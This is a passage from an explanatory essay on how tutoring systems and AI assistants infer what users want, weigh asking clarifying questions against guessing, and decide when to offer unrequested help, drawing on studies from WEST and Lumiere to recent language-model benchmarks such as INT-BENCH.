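In 53% of the conversations about a task, the student sent only one prompt, so there was no second message to show whether the answer had met the need. Another 13% contained at least three debugging requests in a row. Students in these longer exchanges submitted their code an average of 11.9 times, compared with 4.8 for those who sent one prompt, and the gap appeared on both easy and hard tasks. Their final scores were no different, but students could resubmit as often as they liked and solved 98% of the tasks, so the scores had little room to differ. A third debugging request in a row is therefore a better sign of trouble than the first, and a user's eventual success doesn't show how much trouble they had.

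Students also give different amounts of background depending on what they want. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) examined 146 chat transcripts. Most students who asked for code uploaded the instructor's materials, and only a few described the task in their own words. Students who wanted existing code improved typically described the error or the missing piece and didn't rely on those materials. So an assistant tends to receive the task goal when asked to write code, but may have to infer it when asked to improve code, unless the assignment came up earlier in the chat.

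Students' stated aims are a poor guide to their requests. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, had 112 German ninth-graders choose their aims before using a language model to prepare for a mathematics test. The aims included understanding concepts, learning procedures, solving particular problems and finishing as soon as possible. The students' requests matched their stated aims 32.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% expected by chance. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), a provisional analysis of 98 adolescents' chats, 69.7% of students said beforehand that they wanted the AI to check their understanding, but at least half never asked it to check anything. They may have changed their minds once they started, or not known how to ask for what they wanted.

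Abdelghani and colleagues sorted students' requests into those seeking understanding (54%) and those asking the AI to supply or confirm an answer (46%). Once the researchers accounted for the pre-test, a student's overall share of each type didn't help predict their score on a later test without AI. The time students spent chatting or looking at the replies didn't help either.

The change in a student's requests over the conversation did help predict test scores. For each half of the conversation, the researchers subtracted the share of requests for answers from the share of requests for understanding, then compared the two balances. If a student's first four requests include three for understanding and one for an answer, and the last four include one for understanding and three for answers, the balance goes from +0.5 to −0.5, a change of −1. On average, students moved towards asking for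 answers by about 0.2. Those who moved towards understanding did better on the test, and adding the change in balance to pre-test scores raised the share of variation explained from 15.5% to 25.9%.

That result needs replicating before anyone builds on it. The students averaged only about eight relevant messages each, so a single request could shift a student's score by half a point. The tests had few questions, and a language model did most of the classifying, though it agreed well with an expert on the two broad types. Abdelghani and colleagues treat the idea of a tutor that responds to such changes as a hypothesis. The idea fits the error-message study, where the sequence of requests was more informative than any single request.

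The setting also affects what students request, as it did with badly designed hints. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations (12,650 messages) between university students and AI tools. Where the tools were optional, use clustered before deadlines, and 59% of a semester's interactions fell in one exam week. Where an assistant was part of the course, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word. How the course deployed the tool predicted these patterns better than students' preferences or the tool's design did. A bare exam-style question sent to an assistant at midnight may therefore be better evidence of a deadline than of what the person wants.

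Kobler and colleagues also tested how well language models can classify this behaviour. When GPT-5 scored each message for whether the student was exploring or just seeking a solution, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72. When it scored whole conversations at once, the correlation fell to 0.47. A single rating for a conversation doesn't show where a student switches from one kind of request to the other.

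All of these classifications depend on knowing that the person is a student. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to code students' chats with the old categories of help abuse and help avoidance, and its instructions include "fix it for me" as an example of seeking an answer instead of understanding. The user who pasted =SUM(B2:B13)/12 and wrote "fix this" would fall into the same category. That might be fair for a bookkeeping student, but a manager who wants a working formula isn't abusing help.

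### Three messages and what they reveal

A user who writes "Just give me the answer" makes the request clear but not the reason for it. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) uses almost the same words to illustrate *executive* help-seeking, where a student wants someone else to finish the task, as opposed to *instrumental* help-seeking, where the student asks for just enough help to continue alone. But the user might also want a complete example to study, as some of the geometry students may have, or might know the method and want to check a result. Earlier messages can help the assistant tell these goals apart. If the request follows three vague hints, the hints may be the problem. If the user next asks why AVERAGE skips blank cells, they were evidently studying the answer, though the assistant learns this only after giving it.

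There is some evidence that people who ask for solutions learn less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The participants chose how to ask, however, so those who wanted solutions may have differed from the start. (Whether an assistant should ever hold back an answer that a user has asked for is a separate question.)

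An assistant can mistake a request for teaching for a request for an answer. One student in *Observing Without Doing* (2025) pasted a full programming assignment and wrote "do not give me the answer but teach me how to do it". The model replied with complete code, which left the student to understand someone else's solution instead of solving the problem. An assistant can reasonably assume that a user who pastes an assignment and writes nothing else wants it solved, but this student had asked to be taught, and the assistant should have given that instruction more weight than the pasted text.

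When a user replies quickly to a long answer, the content of the reply is usually a better clue to their goal than its speed, and many assistants don't receive message times at all. A user who replies to 400 words in five seconds hasn't read them all, which may look like a student clicking through hints. But the user may have seen in the first line that the assistant had misunderstood, or copied the formula out and tried it. A reply like "No, only the months so far" corrects the task goal, and a new error message shows that the user ran something. Speed wasn't always a bad sign in tutor logs either. In Baker and colleagues' genetics study, students who acted within a few seconds of being told about a known misconception tended to do worse on the later test. But those who made more quick moves of other kinds, apart from gaming, tended to do slightly better, perhaps because they knew the skill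 well.

A pasted error message is good evidence of where the user got stuck, and it shows that they ran something. It doesn't show how many attempts came before, whether they want an explanation or a repair, or what the code was supposed to do. Suppose the spreadsheet user pastes =AVERAGE(B2:B13) along with the error #DIV/0!. If the column is empty because the shop hasn't opened yet, the assistant could wrap the formula so that it shows 0 instead. But AVERAGE gives the same error if every sales figure in the column is stored as text, and then the repair would remove the message and report zero sales for a shop that sold 400 units a month.

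## Choosing between guessing the goal and asking

An assistant that can't tell whether a column is empty or contains text can ask the user. Early tutoring systems seldom asked. PROUST analyzed finished programs without asking the student anything, and BUGGY worked only from a page of answers. In 1988 John Self, a British researcher who had worked on student models since the early 1970s, argued that his field was making its central problem harder than necessary.

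### Self's case for asking

In "Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling" (1990), Self accepted that no program could build a complete and correct model of a student, but he didn't think a tutor needed one. In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS*, Thomson and Mitrovic (2010) adopt his view that a student model's usefulness matters more than its completeness. Self gave four pieces of advice for working with an incomplete model.

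The first was to avoid guessing by designing the program so that students supply the information themselves. The LISP tutor partly did this by having students pick their next goal from a menu.

Self also advised against diagnosing what the tutor can't treat. A tutor with only two lessons on borrowing gains nothing from telling a hundred subtraction bugs apart, since it only has to choose between the two lessons. Stellan Ohlsson had made much the same point in 1986. *Towards Knowledge-Based Tutors* (Sokolnicki, 1991) summarizes Ohlsson's principle as replacing the question of what goes on in the student's head with "What does the tutor need to know in order to teach?"

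Self also wanted tutors to treat a student's beliefs with respect instead of calling every difference from the expert's view a bug. The owner of the shop that closed in September has a good reason to divide by 12. An assistant that calls this a mistake assumes that its own idea of an average is the only sensible one.

Finally, a tutor shouldn't pretend to know everything. A learner using STyLE-OLM, a later program that taught financial terms in English, claimed that the capital market deals in short-term investments. The program asked why, and the learner answered that the market deals in treasury bills, which are short-term investments. The learner then looked at the program's model of the learner's beliefs, saw this answer marked as wrong, and asked about each half. The program confirmed that treasury bills are short-term investments, but said it did not know that the capital market deals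 in them. The learner withdrew the original claim. The program had found the source of the confusion by asking for the learner's reasons instead of guessing them.

Self's timing was good. Vassileva, in *A Three-Dimensional Perspective on the Current Trends in Student Modelling*, reports that researchers had put great effort into diagnosis, or inferring students' beliefs from their work, but had found almost no solutions that worked outside one system's subject. She saw researchers losing interest in diagnosis, perhaps for that reason.

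### What people can't tell you

Asking doesn't always work, because students often don't know the answer. The boy who wrote down the digit he should have carried believed he was adding correctly, so he couldn't have told his teacher what he was doing wrong. The same is true of bugs in general, because people follow a faulty procedure consistently only while it seems right to them.

Many students also rate their own knowledge too high or too low, so, as Thomson and Mitrovic point out, a student model becomes inaccurate if students can edit it freely. Vocabulary is another obstacle. Kay (2001), in *Learner Control*, argues that learners should be able to inspect and correct a system's model of them, but gives the example of a pupil who opens the model and finds an entry called "minuend" (the number you subtract from). A pupil who doesn't know the word can't say whether the entry is right.

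Several systems dealt with this by letting students dispute the model but not overrule it. In Mr. Collins, which taught Portuguese pronouns, the student and the program each rated the student's knowledge of a rule on a four-point scale. If their ratings differed by more than one point, the two discussed the difference. The student could ask for the program's reasons, which might include the student's last five attempts, or challenge the program's rating and answer a question to support the challenge.

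Thomson and Mitrovic built something similar for EER-Tutor, which teaches database design. A student can challenge the program's estimate of what they know, and the program adjusts the estimate based on their answers to its questions. In one example, a student claims to know more about entities than the program estimates. The program asks which sort of words in a problem usually stand for entities. The student says "big words", gets a hint, then says "nouns", and the program raises its estimate. Another student claims to know about identifying relationships but fails twice to produce the term "partial key", so the program lowers its estimate.

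There is a little evidence that letting people negotiate with a program about its model of them makes their self-reports more accurate. Thomson and Mitrovic describe a study of CALMsystem, a science tutor, with 25 British children aged 10 and 11. Those who could negotiate about the model reduced the errors in their self-assessments significantly more than those who could only look at it. However, the children also had to rate themselves after every question, which most adults would not accept from a spreadsheet assistant.

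Questions also interrupt students. A student halfway through a derivation has to stop, work out what the question means and write a reply. Some users of STyLE-OLM found parts of its dialogue confusing or frustrating, even though they had volunteered to discuss their knowledge.

The objections to asking are stronger for some kinds of question than for others. People are bad at describing their own misconceptions, so an assistant does better to set a small test, such as a second subtraction problem for the pupil who wrote 35. If the German ninth-graders are typical, people may not be much better at describing their purpose. But the shop's manager knows whether the blank months should count and can say so in one sentence, while the assistant can't work it out from the formula. Self's advice to ask is strongest for facts like this about the task goal.

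### Asking or interpreting only where the student is stuck

Between interpreting everything and asking about everything there is room for a compromise, which is to save the effort for the moments that need it. Hill and Johnson (1994), in *Situated Plan Attribution for Intelligent Tutoring*, did this for REACT, a program that trained operators of deep space communications stations. (This is the Johnson who had built PROUST.)

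REACT focuses mainly on *impasse points*, where the student has difficulty completing the task, whereas a conventional plan recogniser tries to explain each action as it comes. If the equipment rejects a trainee's command, for example, REACT uses its own model of an expert operator to find what would get the trainee past the obstacle, and bases its advice on that. If the trainee takes an unusual route and it works, REACT doesn't have to explain it.

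This design applies Self's second piece of advice, since a tutor that wasn't going to say anything has no use for an interpretation. It also suits assistants well, because users tend to arrive at an impasse, and a pasted error message shows where they are stuck. The weakness is that a person can go wrong without getting stuck. The spreadsheet user noticed that 300 was too low. But if another shop's sales rose steeply through the year, its average might look plausible even after the division by 12, and the user would copy the figure into a report without reaching an impasse.

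According to VanLehn's survey of tutoring systems, when Andes could not match a student's equation to any correct step, it asked what the student was trying to enter. For example, a student might have to find how hard the floor pushes up on a boy who weighs 735 newtons and holds a 40-newton bag of flour. A student who writes 735 − 40 may have been balancing the forces on the boy and got a sign wrong, or may have thought that the 735 already included the flour and tried to subtract it. If the student replies "the balance of forces", Andes can discuss the direction in which the flour pushes. Without the reply, it would have to guess between the two explanations from one minus sign.

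Here the student can answer easily because Andes asks about an intention rather than a misconception. Andes asks only after its own matching has failed, so students whose equations are correct never see the question.

### When a guess is worth the risk

An assistant can choose between guessing and asking by comparing their expected values. In the earlier example, the user who wrote =SUM(B2:B13)/12 wants an average over either the whole year or the months so far, and the Bayesian update puts the probability of the whole-year goal at 0.72. We can assign a value of +10 to acting on the right goal, −10 to acting on the wrong one, and −2 to asking, for the interruption and delay. We also assume that the user's reply reveals the goal.

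The assistant's best guess has a 72% chance of being right, so the expected value of guessing is 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 10 = 4.4. If the assistant asks, it always acts on the right goal, which is worth 10, minus 2 for asking, or 8. So it should ask, even though its best guess is probably correct.

If the best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing is worth 20*p* − 10 on average, which exceeds the 8 from asking only when *p* is above 0.9. More generally, guessing is better when the chance of being wrong is smaller than the value lost by asking divided by the difference in value between a right and a wrong outcome. Here that ratio is 2 ÷ 20, or one in ten.

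The numbers are invented, and an assistant will rarely know the real values to within a factor of two, but the calculation still shows what the decision depends on. Tutoring researchers have built the same reasoning into working systems. In Mayo and Mitrovic's *Optimising ITS Behaviour with Bayesian Networks and Decision Theory* (2001), the tutor estimates the student's knowledge with a Bayesian network and then uses decision theory to select its next action.

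A wrong guess often does no lasting damage, and then −10 is too low a value for it. If the user sees at once that the assistant has misunderstood, says so and gets the right formula, the exchange might still be worth +6. Guessing then averages 0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × 6 = 8.88, which is better than asking. With those values, guessing would be better whenever the best guess was more likely than not to be right.

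But a wrong guess can only be reversed if somebody notices it. If the user catches half of the wrong guesses, those are worth 6 each and the rest are worth −10, so a wrong guess is worth (6 − 10) ÷ 2 = −2 on average. The value of guessing then falls to 6.64, and the assistant should ask instead. Guessing is the better choice only if the user catches at least about 80% of the errors. An assistant can raise that share by stating its assumption, for instance "this divides by 12 even if some months are blank". If doing so raises the share to 90%, guessing is worth about 8.4.

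Asking is also less worthwhile when the user's answer is unreliable. Suppose users sometimes misread the question, or reply "yes" just to move on, so that their replies are right only 80% of the time. The assistant then acts on the right goal in 80% of cases. After subtracting 2 for asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 4, which is slightly worse than guessing.

| | Guess | Ask |
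|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses do lasting damage, answer always right | 4.4 | 8 |
| User notices and corrects every wrong guess | 8.9 | 8 |
| User notices half of them | 6.6 | 8 |
| Lasting damage again, but answer right 80% of the time | 4.4 | 4 |

If the user's answer were right only 70% of the time, the question would be worthless. The assistant started out 72% sure that the user wanted the yearly average, so even after a contrary reply, the yearly average would still be slightly more likely. The assistant would do the same thing whatever the user said, and would lose 2 by asking.

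The cost of the question varies even more than its reliability. In a live chat it may be ten seconds. For an agent that a user has left running overnight, a question at midnight means that nothing happens until morning. If that raises the cost from 2 to 12, asking is worth −2, and a guess with a clear note of the assumption looks much better, provided the action can be undone. An agent about to delete the old sales figures is in a different position, because a wrong guess there may cost far more than 10. (It can also hold back and wait for more evidence, which is a decision about timing.)

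### What language models do with unclear requests

Language models can ask a clarifying question about an arbitrary request and understand the reply, which no program could do until a few years ago. But experiments from 2025 found that they had trouble noticing that something was missing, choosing what to ask, and recovering after a wrong start.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, tested coding agents on real bug reports from open-source projects. They had a model rewrite each report to leave out details a programmer would need. Some agents got the full report, some got only the vague one, and others got the vague one and could question a simulated user, a language model that had the full report. Being able to ask questions improved the agents' results on vague reports by up to 74%. But the models had difficulty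 telling vague reports from complete ones, so they couldn't be relied on to decide for themselves when to ask.

Noticing that information is missing is also easier than knowing which question to ask. For *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang removed exactly one necessary fact from each of a set of problems in mathematics, logic and planning. A shopping problem might give the number of notebooks but not the price. The model had to pick from a list the one question whose answer would make the problem solvable. Leading models did very well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. Some could solve the complete version of a problem but not identify what was missing from the incomplete one.

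Models do worst when they have to recover from a wrong guess. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or a database query, and split them into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance averaged 39% lower than when the model got the full instruction at the start. Most of that loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so the rewording was not the main cause.

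They attribute this to models filling the gaps with assumptions in the first few messages, producing a full solution too early, and then relying on it even when the user supplies facts that contradict it. The models' best runs got only a little worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. GPT-5.4 failed in a similar way when it committed early with the lettered blocks.

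For the spreadsheet, this would mean an assistant that starts by assuming a yearly average may keep patching the SUM formula after the user has written "we've only had nine months". To fix this, the assistant or the user can combine everything said so far into one statement of the task and start again from that.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that models answer when they should ask because of how people rate replies during training. A rater who sees one message and two possible replies tends to prefer the one that looks like an answer. The researchers instead rated a clarifying question by simulating the user's reply and the model's final answer. Models trained this way gave answers that fitted users' different intended meanings about 5% better on a standard accuracy measure. The gain is modest, but it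 supports their explanation.

All of these models are old by the end of 2026, and current assistants may do a good deal better. The simulated users are a more lasting problem. They answer every question correctly and never get annoyed or leave. In the calculation above, this means that asking has no downside and the reply is always right, which favours asking as much as possible. An assistant trained only with such users could learn to ask far too many questions.

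### Questions worth asking

A good clarifying question gets a different answer under each explanation that is still possible. Asking "If some months are blank, should I still divide by 12?" would distinguish the manager with nine months of sales from the owner of the shop that closed in September. Asking "Do all twelve months have figures?" would not, because both would say no.

A question is also worth asking only if the answer would change what the assistant does. The third possible goal was to spread the sales so far over twelve equal payments. A user with that goal and the owner who wants a yearly average both need SUM divided by 12, and in both cases the fault must lie somewhere else. Asking which goal the user has would tell the assistant something true about the user but leave its reply the same, so Self would advise against asking.

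The assistant should check what it can before asking the user. If it can open the spreadsheet, it can count the blank cells itself and ask only what they mean.

The user has to be able to answer the question, so the assistant usually has to put it in terms of the user's own work. "Do you want the mean of the non-null observations?" uses terms the user may not know, like Kay's "minuend". A concrete choice is easier, such as "For a shop with nine months of 400, do you want to see 400 or 300?" The user can answer in one word without knowing what AVERAGE does to a blank cell, and the assistant can work back from the number to the formula.

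One question at a time is normally enough, and the most useful one should come first because many users won't answer a second. The question should allow an answer that isn't on the list. A user who wants neither 400 nor 300 may write "neither, I need it per week", which no calculation over the two original goals would have revealed.

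## Deciding when to step in

An assistant asks a clarifying question after someone has requested help. A program that watches a person work, such as a tutoring system or an assistant built into a spreadsheet, also has to decide whether to offer help when nobody has asked. Offering it too early interrupts people who were doing fine, and waiting too long leaves others stuck.

### A coach that mostly kept quiet

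Burton and Brown (1979), two of the researchers behind BUGGY, met this problem with WEST, a program they describe in *An investigation of computer coaching for informal learning activities*. WEST coached children while they played "How the West Was Won", a game in which players practise arithmetic by racing along a board of 70 spaces. On each turn a player gets three numbers from spinners, combines them into an expression that uses no operation twice, and moves by the result. Landing on a town or a shortcut carries the player further, and landing on the opponent sends the opponent back.

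In one example, a player stands on space 38, one space behind the opponent, and spins 2, 1 and 2. The player enters 2 + 1 × 2 and moves 4 spaces. It would have been better to move 1 space and hit the opponent, 2 and reach a town, or 6 and reach a shortcut. The player could have moved 6 just by adding brackets, (2 + 1) × 2.

A weak move in WEST's arithmetic board game broke no rule, so there was no wrong answer to diagnose. WEST had to infer a player's weaknesses from the better moves they missed. An expert program worked out those moves for the same board and numbers, and WEST noted which skills each required. If a player never used brackets, WEST counted that as evidence of a weakness only on turns when the expert would have used them.

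A missed move usually requires several skills, and WEST couldn't tell which one the player lacked. It spread the blame roughly equally among them and waited for a pattern to appear over many turns. It also disregarded any skill that the player had used in the last three moves, in case the player had just learned it.

WEST spoke only if a skill the player seemed to lack was also one that a better move required. Even then, several rules could keep it quiet:

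- It used an alternative move as an example only if the result was dramatically better than the player's own.
- If the player was about to lose, it suggested only moves that would prevent the loss.
- It never commented on two turns in a row.
- It left new players alone until they had had a chance to discover the game for themselves.

Burton and Brown favored this restraint because they thought that whenever a coach tells a student something, it is "robbing him of the opportunity to discover it for himself". But they also saw that a coach can say too little. A child who always adds the first two numbers and multiplies by the third can play like that indefinitely without noticing the towns and shortcuts. That child practices one calculation per turn instead of the dozens involved in comparing possible moves.

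A player may also skip a good move because they want something else. Burton and Brown give the example of a child who bumps the opponent at every opportunity because the graphics are pretty, and of another who only wants to make the coach talk. WEST's records of such players look inconsistent, since they use a skill when the expert wouldn't and don't use it when the expert would. When the inconsistencies built up, WEST replayed the player's past moves under other strategies from a list. If one made the record much more consistent, WEST used that strategy to evaluate the player.

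This worked in tests with simulated players, but only because the game is small enough for someone to list the likely strategies. Even so, the list had gaps. One of the student teachers who tried WEST rejected its advice because following it would have left him "vulnerable to attack", a consideration the expert program didn't include.

In a classroom comparison, children with the coach bumped the opponent 54% of the time when that was the best move, compared with 18% for children without it. The coached children also used five kinds of expression that the others never used when those were the best choice. To Burton and Brown's surprise, the coached children enjoyed the game considerably more. But Burton and Brown reported no group sizes or statistical tests, and the figures measure how the children played, not how much arithmetic they learned.

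### A threshold for speaking

WEST's rules weigh the good that a comment might do against the harm of an unnecessary one. The same comparison works with numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the person needs help, *B* the benefit of help that is needed, and *C* the cost of help that isn't. Stepping in is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and staying silent is worth 0. Stepping in is therefore better when

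*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If needed help does 3 units of good and unneeded help does 1 unit of harm, the assistant should step in when the probability that the user needs help is above 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.25. If needed help does only 1 unit of good and unneeded help does 2 units of harm, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 0.67.

In the knowledge-tracing example, the estimated probability of knowing the skill after one wrong answer was 0.53 for the accountant and 0.08 for the beginner. Their probabilities of needing help were therefore 0.47 and 0.92. A tutor would help both at the lower threshold but only the beginner at the higher one.

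Some of WEST's rules fit this formula. Requiring a dramatically better move before commenting raises *B*. The ban on two comments in a row makes sense if each interruption annoys people more than the last and so raises *C*.

The formula assumes that help given to someone who needs it is the right help, which is often false. Suppose the tutor diagnoses the problem correctly only half the time, and a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as an unneeded comment. The tutor should then step in only when the probability that the person needs help *and* gets the right kind exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the tutor should wait until *p*, the probability that the person needs help, is above 0.5.

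The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose *p* is 0.4, *B* is 3 and *C* is 1. Stepping in now is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so by the formula the tutor should do it. But if another minute would show whether the person is really stuck, and help would then still be worth 2.5, waiting is worth 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. A tutor that can wait should often do so even when the probability of need is above the threshold.

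### From Lumiere to the paper clip

Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research tried to bring this kind of reasoning to office software. Their Lumiere project, which began in 1993, produced a prototype for Excel that detected signs such as a long pause, a search through several menus or a series of undone actions. A Bayesian network used these signs, a profile of the user's skills and any question the user had typed to estimate what the user was trying to do and how likely they were to want help. The prototype opened a window of suggestions without being asked only if the estimated need passed a threshold, which the user could set.

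Most people encountered this research through the Office Assistant, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office 97. It used Bayesian methods to interpret typed questions but left out much of the other research, as Horvitz and his colleagues explained in a 1998 paper. The product kept no lasting profile of the user's skills. It used only a few recent actions and didn't combine them with the words of the user's question. Most importantly for the timing of help, simple rules triggered the unrequested tips, with no estimate of whether the user needed one.

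Someone who typed "Dear" at the top of a page therefore got an offer of help writing a letter, even if they wrote letters all day. The rule detected the task quite well but left out *p*, the part of the calculation that differs between a new user and a secretary with twenty years' experience. Many users disliked the paper clip, and Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001. The paper clip's unpopularity isn't good evidence against Lumiere's approach, because hardly any of those users had experienced it.

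### Hints on request and hints by prediction

Two experiments with tutoring systems seem to give conflicting results on whether unrequested help works. In *Hints* (2010), Razzaq and Heffernan compared hints that pupils asked for with hints that appeared automatically after every wrong answer. The pupils, aged 12 to 14, used ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor. Each worked on two algebra topics in one class period, one with requested hints and the other with automatic hints. They took the same four-problem test before and after each topic.

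Scores rose by 13.7 percentage points when pupils got hints on request and by 4.1 points when hints came automatically, which is about half a problem and a sixth of a problem on a four-problem test. These figures cover only the 61 pupils who finished both topics, and the uncertainty is large, with a standardised difference of 0.35 and a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.74. The advantage came mainly from pupils who asked for many hints, while those who asked for few did about equally well either way. Razzaq and Heffernan suggest that the pupils who asked for many hints may have been good at judging when to ask, and that some of those who asked for few may have been avoiding help they needed.

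*Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) reports that unrequested hints worked better when the tutor tried to predict which students would need them. The study used Deep Thought, a tutor in which undergraduates build logic proofs one statement at a time. A step can be correct without helping to finish the proof, so the researchers needed a way to recognise unproductive work that contains no errors.

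They used the solutions of 796 earlier students to score each position in a proof. A position scores highly if students who passed through it tended to reach a short proof. A step is inefficient if it leaves the student in a worse position than the one the problem started from. The researchers then combined efficiency with speed, where a slow step is one that takes longer than three quarters of earlier students' steps on the same problem:

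| | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient step | No help needed | No help needed |
| First inefficient step in a row | No help needed (a reasonable guess) | Help needed |
| Further inefficient steps | Help needed | Help needed |

Like WEST's rules, this scheme lets a student try something and see that it doesn't work. But labelling a step as unproductive after the student has taken it is too late to prevent it, so Maniktala and colleagues trained a program to predict the label before the student began the step. They tuned it to miss few unproductive steps, and on earlier data it caught about 90% of them. Its overall accuracy was higher when the student's position matched one in the records, with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.62 when it didn't match and 0.5 for guessing.

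In the experiment, 111 students finished the tutor as homework. All could ask for hints, and 66 also received an unrequested hint whenever the program predicted an unproductive step. On a harder test without hints, those 66 took 18 minutes on average, compared with 29 for the others. They also found shorter proofs, but that result is less certain because the reported *p*-value of 0.04 appears to come from a test only for differences in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08.

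The students with predicted hints also asked for fewer hints themselves, 6 on average compared with 14 for students who got hints only on request. They typically worked on a step for 44 seconds before asking, compared with 21. So the unrequested hints don't seem to have made them lazier. But they got far more hints in total, 34 compared with 14, and the extra hints might have produced the benefit regardless of when they came.

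To see whether the timing of hints matters, Maniktala and colleagues looked at earlier classes, where the tutor had given unrequested hints at random on at least a third of steps. There, students who received more of these hints tended to take longer on the later test (a correlation of 0.49). In the new group, whose hints came at predicted moments, there was almost no relationship (0.04). This supports the view that timing matters, but the groups came from different semesters and received different amounts of help. A better test would give two groups the same number of hints, one at random moments and the other at predicted ones. The researchers note that this is hard to arrange because nobody knows beforehand how many hints the predictions will trigger.

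The two experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Hints after every error | Hints on predicted need |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A wrong answer | A forecast that the next step will be unproductive |
| Students | Middle-school pupils | Undergraduates |
| Time | One class period | Up to ten days |
| What a hint gave | Advice, ending with the answer | A statement to aim for, which the student still had to justify |
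| Measure | Gain on the same four problems | Time and length of proof on five harder problems |

The trigger is probably an important part of the explanation. A wrong answer is weak evidence of need, because it may be a slip that the pupil would have corrected a moment later. Giving a hint after every error means helping pupils however unlikely they are to need it. The forecast is based on more evidence, and unrequested hints appeared on only about 23% of steps.

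Familiarity may also explain some of it, since Razzaq and Heffernan's pupils had spent the year asking for hints and had one class period to get used to hints that appeared by themselves. The form of the hint could matter as well. A companion study, *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (Maniktala, Cody and colleagues, 2020), found that students used unrequested hints more when these appeared inside the workspace as partly finished steps than as text messages. The same paper cites earlier studies in which unrequested hints helped weaker students or saved time for struggling ones. Razzaq and Heffernan found no such difference between stronger and weaker pupils.

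An assistant would have trouble copying Deep Thought's method, because the forecasts relied on hundreds of solutions to the same problems and were much worse for positions no earlier student had reached. A user's own spreadsheet is nearly always in a state nobody has reached before.

### INT-BENCH: when language models choose to interrupt

Language models can comment on any work without such records, but they still have to choose when to comment. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces INT-BENCH, a test of this choice in which one model plays a student and another plays a teacher. The test has 1,500 problems, divided equally between debugging code, mathematics and brain teasers. The student, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, first works through each problem alone and writes out its reasoning. The teacher then reads that reasoning 50 characters at a time, and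 after each piece it must either wait or intervene. It can intervene only once, and if it does, the student continues from that point with the teacher's message in view.

Teo and colleagues tested four models as teachers, with three runs on every problem. The teachers intervened on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. In a second condition, the teachers saw the whole attempt and were told whether the final answer was right before deciding whether and where they would have stepped in. They then chose to intervene on 54% of problems, on average 56% of the way through.

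The student's own success rate makes these figures easier to interpret. It solved 43% of the problems without help, so 57% went wrong, which is close to the 54% on which fully informed teachers intervened. With full information, teachers stepped in on fewer than 3% of the problems that the student had solved. They seem to have followed a simple rule, which was to step in if the answer was wrong. Without the verdict, most of them stepped in anyway, as these rates for problems the student would have solved alone show:

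| Teacher, reading as the student works | Code | Mathematics | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 13% | 26% |

Gemini's results show that the task doesn't force a teacher to interrupt. GPT-5.2, however, usually stepped in after the first 50 characters, when the student had barely restated the problem. It still stepped in after the first piece when the researchers showed it 300 characters or a whole sentence at a time. Telling it to intervene only "if truly necessary" didn't change this. The researchers tried these variations only with GPT-5.2 on code problems, so other models might respond better to such an instruction.

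Stepping in early can be reasonable. The student failed 86% of the brain teasers, so a teacher that knew this could justify speaking before reading anything. The student failed only 30% of the mathematics problems, but even that is above the 0.25 threshold and would favour stepping in if the decision were now or never. However, the teacher could have kept reading without penalty and still used its one message later, so speaking early gave up information with no benefit.

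Choosing repeatedly whether to speak may explain some of the interruptions by the more patient models. A typical attempt contained roughly 25 pieces of 50 characters. A teacher with a 5% chance of speaking after each piece would speak at least once in 72% of such attempts. An assistant that decides after every edit whether to step in has the same problem, so it needs a much stricter standard for stepping in than one that decides only once.

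The interventions raised the student's success on the current problem. Of those made while reading along, 25.5% corrected a wrong answer and 5.4% made a right answer wrong, a net gain of about 20 percentage points. With full information, the net gain was 30 points, and only 1.2% of interventions made a right answer wrong.

### How people handled the same task

Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people online to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers, using the same student reasoning. Half of the people read the reasoning as it unfolded, and half saw the whole attempt first.

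| Reading along, 30 brain teasers | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an intervention | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of intervention | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Interventions that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

One puzzle shows the difference. It lists words that change letter by letter from BEETROOT to YOURSELF, and the solution is the advice "be true to yourself". GPT-5.2 interrupted after the student had written 50 characters describing the list, and told it that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to". A person let the student work through the whole list and reach the word YOURSELF, then suggested saying the phrase out loud. (How much a hint should reveal is a separate decision from its timing, but a teacher who speaks before seeing any of the student's thinking has little to build a smaller hint on.)

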